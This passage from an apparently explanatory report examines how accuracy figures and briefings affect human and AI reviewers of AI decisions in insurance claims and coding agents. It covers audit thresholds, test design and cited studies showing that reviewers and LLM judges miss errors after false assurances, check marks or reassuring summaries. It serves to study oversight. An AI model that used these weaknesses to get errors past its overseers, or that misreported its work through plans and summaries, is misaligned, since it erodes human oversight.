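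The limit of ten also misses real changes. If the model's accuracy has fallen to 90%, a single audit will reach the limit only 55% of the time. If the company added up the last three months and set a limit of 23 errors in 300 decisions, it would detect a fall to 90% more than nine times out of ten, and the chance of a false alarm would still be about 3%. A sudden fall takes longer to show up in the three-month total, so the company could use both limits.

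When the developer updates the model or the company starts to insure a new kind of property, the earlier cases are no longer a fair sample. The manager should then withdraw the old figure immediately and tell reviewers that the accuracy is unknown until the next audit. Otherwise they would still have the old figure in mind, and their experience with the model may not fully correct that impression.

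### When the truth never becomes known

All of this depends on someone finding out which decisions were wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late, reflects other causes as well as the advice, or doesn't come at all.

Partial feedback can be misleading. A customer may complain if the company denies her valid claim, but she probably won't if it pays her money she wasn't owed. In the example from section 2, the model makes 34 wrong denials and 16 wrong approvals in 1,000 claims. If half of the wrong denials lead to complaints and none of the wrong approvals are discovered, the company learns of only 17 errors and will think the model is 98.3% accurate instead of 95%.

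For some claims, even a careful audit won't produce a certain answer. Suppose two senior adjusters decide the same claims separately and agree on 88% of them, and the model agrees with each adjuster on 88%. The manager can tell reviewers only that the model agrees with senior adjusters as often as they agree with each other. It would be wrong to call the model 88% accurate, because it may be as good as the adjusters or it may have learned their mistakes from their past decisions.

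Planted errors still work here, but only for claims with clear answers, so the company can't use them to test whether reviewers catch doubtful claims. If reviewers start with as much trust as Jones and colleagues' participants did, leaving out the accuracy figure won't make them cautious. The company would do better to use the arrangement from section 8, in which reviewers judge first and a second person settles disagreements.

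## Testing a reliability statement on your own overseers

The audit in section 9 put the insurance model's accuracy at about 90%, and the manager could word that figure in several ways. None of the experiments so far used her reviewers, her claims or her model, so she has good reason to test the wordings before she adopts one.

### Designing the test

She could assign reviewers at random to four groups, or *arms*, whose briefings differ in a single line:

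- **No figure:** nothing about accuracy.
- **Overall figure:** "The model is right on about 90% of claims."
- **Error wording:** "The model is wrong on about 10% of claims."
- **Figures by task type:** "The model is right on about 98% of claims where nobody disputes fault and about 58% of claims where somebody does."

The statement in section 7 also gave the reviewers' own accuracy. She should leave that out here, because otherwise she couldn't tell which piece of information caused any change.

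Every reviewer then judges the same 100 old claims, for which the company knows the right answers. Ten of the claims have wrong decisions, two among the 80 undisputed claims and eight among the 20 disputed ones, so the batch closely matches the figures in the briefings. The wrong decisions should be ones the model actually made, since errors people invent may be easier to spot.

The company records each reviewer's catch rate, false alarm rate and time per claim, and calculates her sensitivity and criterion from the two rates. It should also ask for a reason with every rejection, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects a wrong decision for a mistaken reason gets credit for a catch. Chen and colleagues asked their AI overseers for reasons and found that in 98% of catches, the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. At the end, each reviewer should estimate how many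 of the decisions were right. Her estimate helps to show whether she took in the briefing, and whether reviewers in the no-figure arm heard the number from colleagues.

Section 2's arithmetic predicts that overseers will catch many more errors with reliability figures by task type than with one overall figure. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overseer in that example catches 24% of the errors when she assumes the model is 90% reliable on every claim. When she assumes 58% for disputed claims and 98% for the rest, she catches about 57%, nearly all of them in disputed claims. The test would show whether real reviewers come close to this.

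Before it collects any data, the company should write down its main comparison, its rules for excluding people and the result that would change its mind. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, show the risk of choosing after seeing the data. They tried several ways of making a language model more sceptical of false assurances about computer code and picked the one that worked best, which was to present the assurances as claims to verify. On the code used to pick it, this method raised the share of vulnerable code that the model detected from 64% to 82%. On new code, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

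### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive. If every judgment were independent, the number of wrong outputs that each arm would have to judge is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. This comes to about 170.

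The judgments aren't independent, because some reviewers catch most errors and others catch few. The *intra-class correlation*, ρ, measures how alike one person's judgments are. If each reviewer judges *m* wrong outputs, the company has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten wrong outputs each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each arm needs about 480 judgments, or 48 reviewers.

Four arms would take 192 reviewers, or 48 per arm, and at six minutes a claim each reviewer would spend ten hours on the test. Comparing each of the three statements with the no-figure arm, while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, would take about 64 reviewers per arm. Giving each reviewer more errors to find doesn't help much. With 20 wrong outputs per reviewer, an arm would still need 41 reviewers, and no number of errors would bring that below 34.

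Many companies don't have that many reviewers. A company with 40 could split them into two groups of 20, but it could reliably detect only a fall of about 23 points or more. Even if it found no difference between the groups, the 95% interval would include a fall of 16 points, so it could not conclude that the figure was harmless. It could improve its chances of detecting a smaller fall by having everyone review a batch before the briefing and comparing how much each person's results changed.

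The test would also reveal little about errors in undisputed claims. Each reviewer sees only two of those, which gives 96 judgments per arm, enough to detect a change of about 22 points but not a much smaller one.

### Reading the results

The table gives invented results for the no-figure arm and two possible results for the arm that read the overall figure. In both possible results, the catch rate falls from 60% to 45%.

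| Arm | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (*c*) | Threshold | Minutes per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No figure | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Overall figure, stricter criterion | 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Overall figure, less checking | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

In the middle row, only the criterion has changed. Per 1,000 claims, reviewers miss 15 more errors and raise 45 fewer false alarms. The company gains if a missed error is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. If it is worse than that, the company should tell reviewers how serious a missed error is and test again.

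In the bottom row, reviewers have become worse at recognizing errors, and they spend a third less time on each claim. The criterion *c* has also risen, but only because the midpoint between right and wrong outputs, from which it is measured, has moved. The threshold, *e* to the power of *c* × d′, has barely changed, so reviewers demand about as much evidence as before. They save 2,000 minutes per 1,000 claims and miss 15 more errors. If each missed error takes 300 minutes to sort out, as in section 2, the company is 2,500 minutes worse off.

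A test planned around the catch rate measures d′ less precisely. If false alarms vary between reviewers as much as catches do, the 95% interval for the drop in d′ in the bottom row runs from about 0 to 0.8. The time per claim is therefore also important evidence.

An analyst who calculates d′ for each reviewer also needs to correct for small numbers. If a reviewer catches all ten errors, the catch rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognize AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

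### How such tests mislead

Planting errors makes reviewers more watchful if it raises the share of wrong decisions they see, as in section 9. The batch above avoids this problem because the model is also wrong on a tenth of ordinary claims. But if the model were 99% accurate, each reviewer would need to check 1,000 claims to see ten errors, and the company would be tempted to plant ten in 100 instead. If the overseer in section 2 adjusted to that rate, she would catch 24% of the errors instead of 1%, so the test would greatly overstate how well she catches errors in ordinary work. It would also miss the low-prevalence effect, because errors would no longer be rare.

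Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They found and fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51% afterward. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

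Participants also know that someone is watching, which may make them more careful than usual. Those in this experiment wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. But a test can also make people less careful, and one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Mixing the test claims into ordinary work over several weeks would reduce both problems. Reviewers would know that the company plants errors, as section 9 recommends, but not which claims are planted.

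Comparisons between arms are more trustworthy than the catch rates, because every arm has the same distractions. But if the test makes everyone so alert that they catch nearly everything, the comparison won't show that a briefing is harmful.

Ten errors are also a small sample of the ways a model can be wrong. In the programming experiment, people fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers' pilot had not revealed. Giving every arm the same outputs keeps a hard error from favoring one briefing, but a different briefing might win with ten other errors. The company should therefore draw the errors at random from its audits and repeat the test on a second batch if it can.

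Planted errors are needed because the acceptance rate in ordinary work can mislead. In the invented results, reviewers accept 85% of decisions when they see no figure. The rate rises to 91% if the figure makes their criterion for rejecting a decision stricter, but only to 86.5% if it makes them check less. A manager who watched only this rate would worry about the larger rise, which may be harmless, and overlook the smaller one, which loses 2,500 minutes.

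Activity logs are not much better. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but participants fixed the defect in only 28.

### Reviewing long outputs, code and agents

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used short outputs with one right answer. But a coding agent may change a dozen files, and a web-browsing agent may take fifty steps before it reports back. None of the studies below varied what people read about the agent's reliability, so how well the earlier results apply to agents is partly a matter of judgment.

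A high reliability figure probably still leads reviewers to accept more of an agent's work. They rarely have an answer of their own to defend, and checking takes longer, so they have a better excuse to skip it when the figure is high. The six-minute check in section 2 was worthwhile up to an accuracy of 97.5%. If it took 30 minutes, it would be worthwhile only up to 87.5%, and a reviewer who read that the model was 90% accurate could reasonably stop checking. Long outputs may contain more serious errors, which would raise that limit.

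Reviewers of agents also rely on signs of quality that may matter more to them than any briefing. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. They seldom watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the result, using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had then done.
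- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's own summary.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement means less when models share errors (section 2). The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. Some developers were much more careful with important code, and one read and approved every line.

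The programming experiment suggests that the shortcuts let errors through. All participants had read that the automatic check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. They still missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in about four-fifths of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 34 of the 43, they produced no evidence that could have exposed the defect. Some relied on the compulsory check alone, and many others reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. They had the evidence but failed to recognize it in only five cases.

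Checking code differs from the standard signal detection model because an overseer may see no evidence of an error until she looks in the right place. A reliability statement is therefore more likely to do harm by making her search less than by making her require more evidence before she reports an error, so a test on code reviewers should record what they tried as well as how long they took. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it.

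Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Developers who trust the agent most on subjects they know least rely on it where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

A clearer display of the agent's work may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people the results of an agent's web research, half of which were wrong. One display showed the agent's steps. The other added a list of the task's requirements, with a green check mark next to each one the agent rated as met. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. They found errors faster with the list, but when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without it.

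A check mark is a reliability statement about one part of an output. In this study, it seems to have reassured people without helping them catch more errors, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit. Many participants also redid the research themselves, and several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life, so people might catch fewer errors at work with either display.

An experiment lasting an hour or two also can't show the effects of months of reviewing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who constantly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them, and that relying on agents erodes the skills needed to check them. This is a position paper, and its evidence on agents is still early. In the programming experiment, attention seemed to fade within minutes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that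 came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating.

A catch rate also measures only part of an overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting errors from taking over when an AI system fails. If an agent can delete files or send payments, the overseer may have to stop it partway through a task, and a test on finished outputs doesn't measure whether they would do so in time.

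For code, the most useful figure may be how often work that passes the tests is still wrong. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which the most common concern, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. A developer who knows that her agent's code is 90% accurate overall, and then sees every test pass, will reasonably assume that this piece is better than average, but she would need the error rate for code that passes the tests to know how much better.

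### When the overseer is a language model

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, and Liu and Gao tested whether such overseers defer as people do. They asked 11 language models, or versions of models, to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from a tool that analyzes code without running it. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The models could have caught either kind of false note by reading the code.

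A DeepSeek model detected 75% of real flaws when given true notes about the code, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same parts. In four of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, the drop was 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model and sometimes improved it, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

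The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When a separate request told it to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Like the people in section 4 who missed failures in the flight simulator, it could mostly recognize the problem but often hadn't checked for it. On new code, showing the model which notes had failed the separate check raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could be chance.

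An official record that omits a problem can have the same effect as an assurance that there is none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The models saw summaries of both standards, and sometimes a line from a record that wrongly listed the old one as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations without the record and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

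A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all the models except Gemma. It also brought back the false alarms the models had raised without the record. The warning mostly returned the models to their earlier behavior and did not make them better at telling outdated standards from current ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues in section 2, whose AI overseers grew more suspicious after reading a detailed account of how another model had checked its work. The results may differ because that account came from the model under review, and the overseers had read that it was sometimes wrong, whereas a tool's notes or an official record may look like independent evidence.

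None of these three studies gave the models an accuracy figure. Lijo did, and his AI reviewers checked less after reading an error rate that was too low. So model overseers, like people, can stop checking what they have reason to think is fine. But there is much less evidence on how they respond to an overall accuracy figure than to assurances about particular details.

A company can cheaply test how a reliability statement affects a model reviewer by putting each of the four briefings into the model's instructions. It can also show the model every claim twice, once with the right decision and once with the wrong one. This repetition would reveal the test to a human reviewer, but not to a model that starts each review afresh. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since Liu and Gao found large differences even between models from the same developer.

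Running the same model again on the same claims adds little information, and adding other models adds less than it seems to. The multiplier for human reviewers applies here too, and it is 2.9 for ten models with the error correlation that Hossain and colleagues found. For a more precise result, the company should add more claims.
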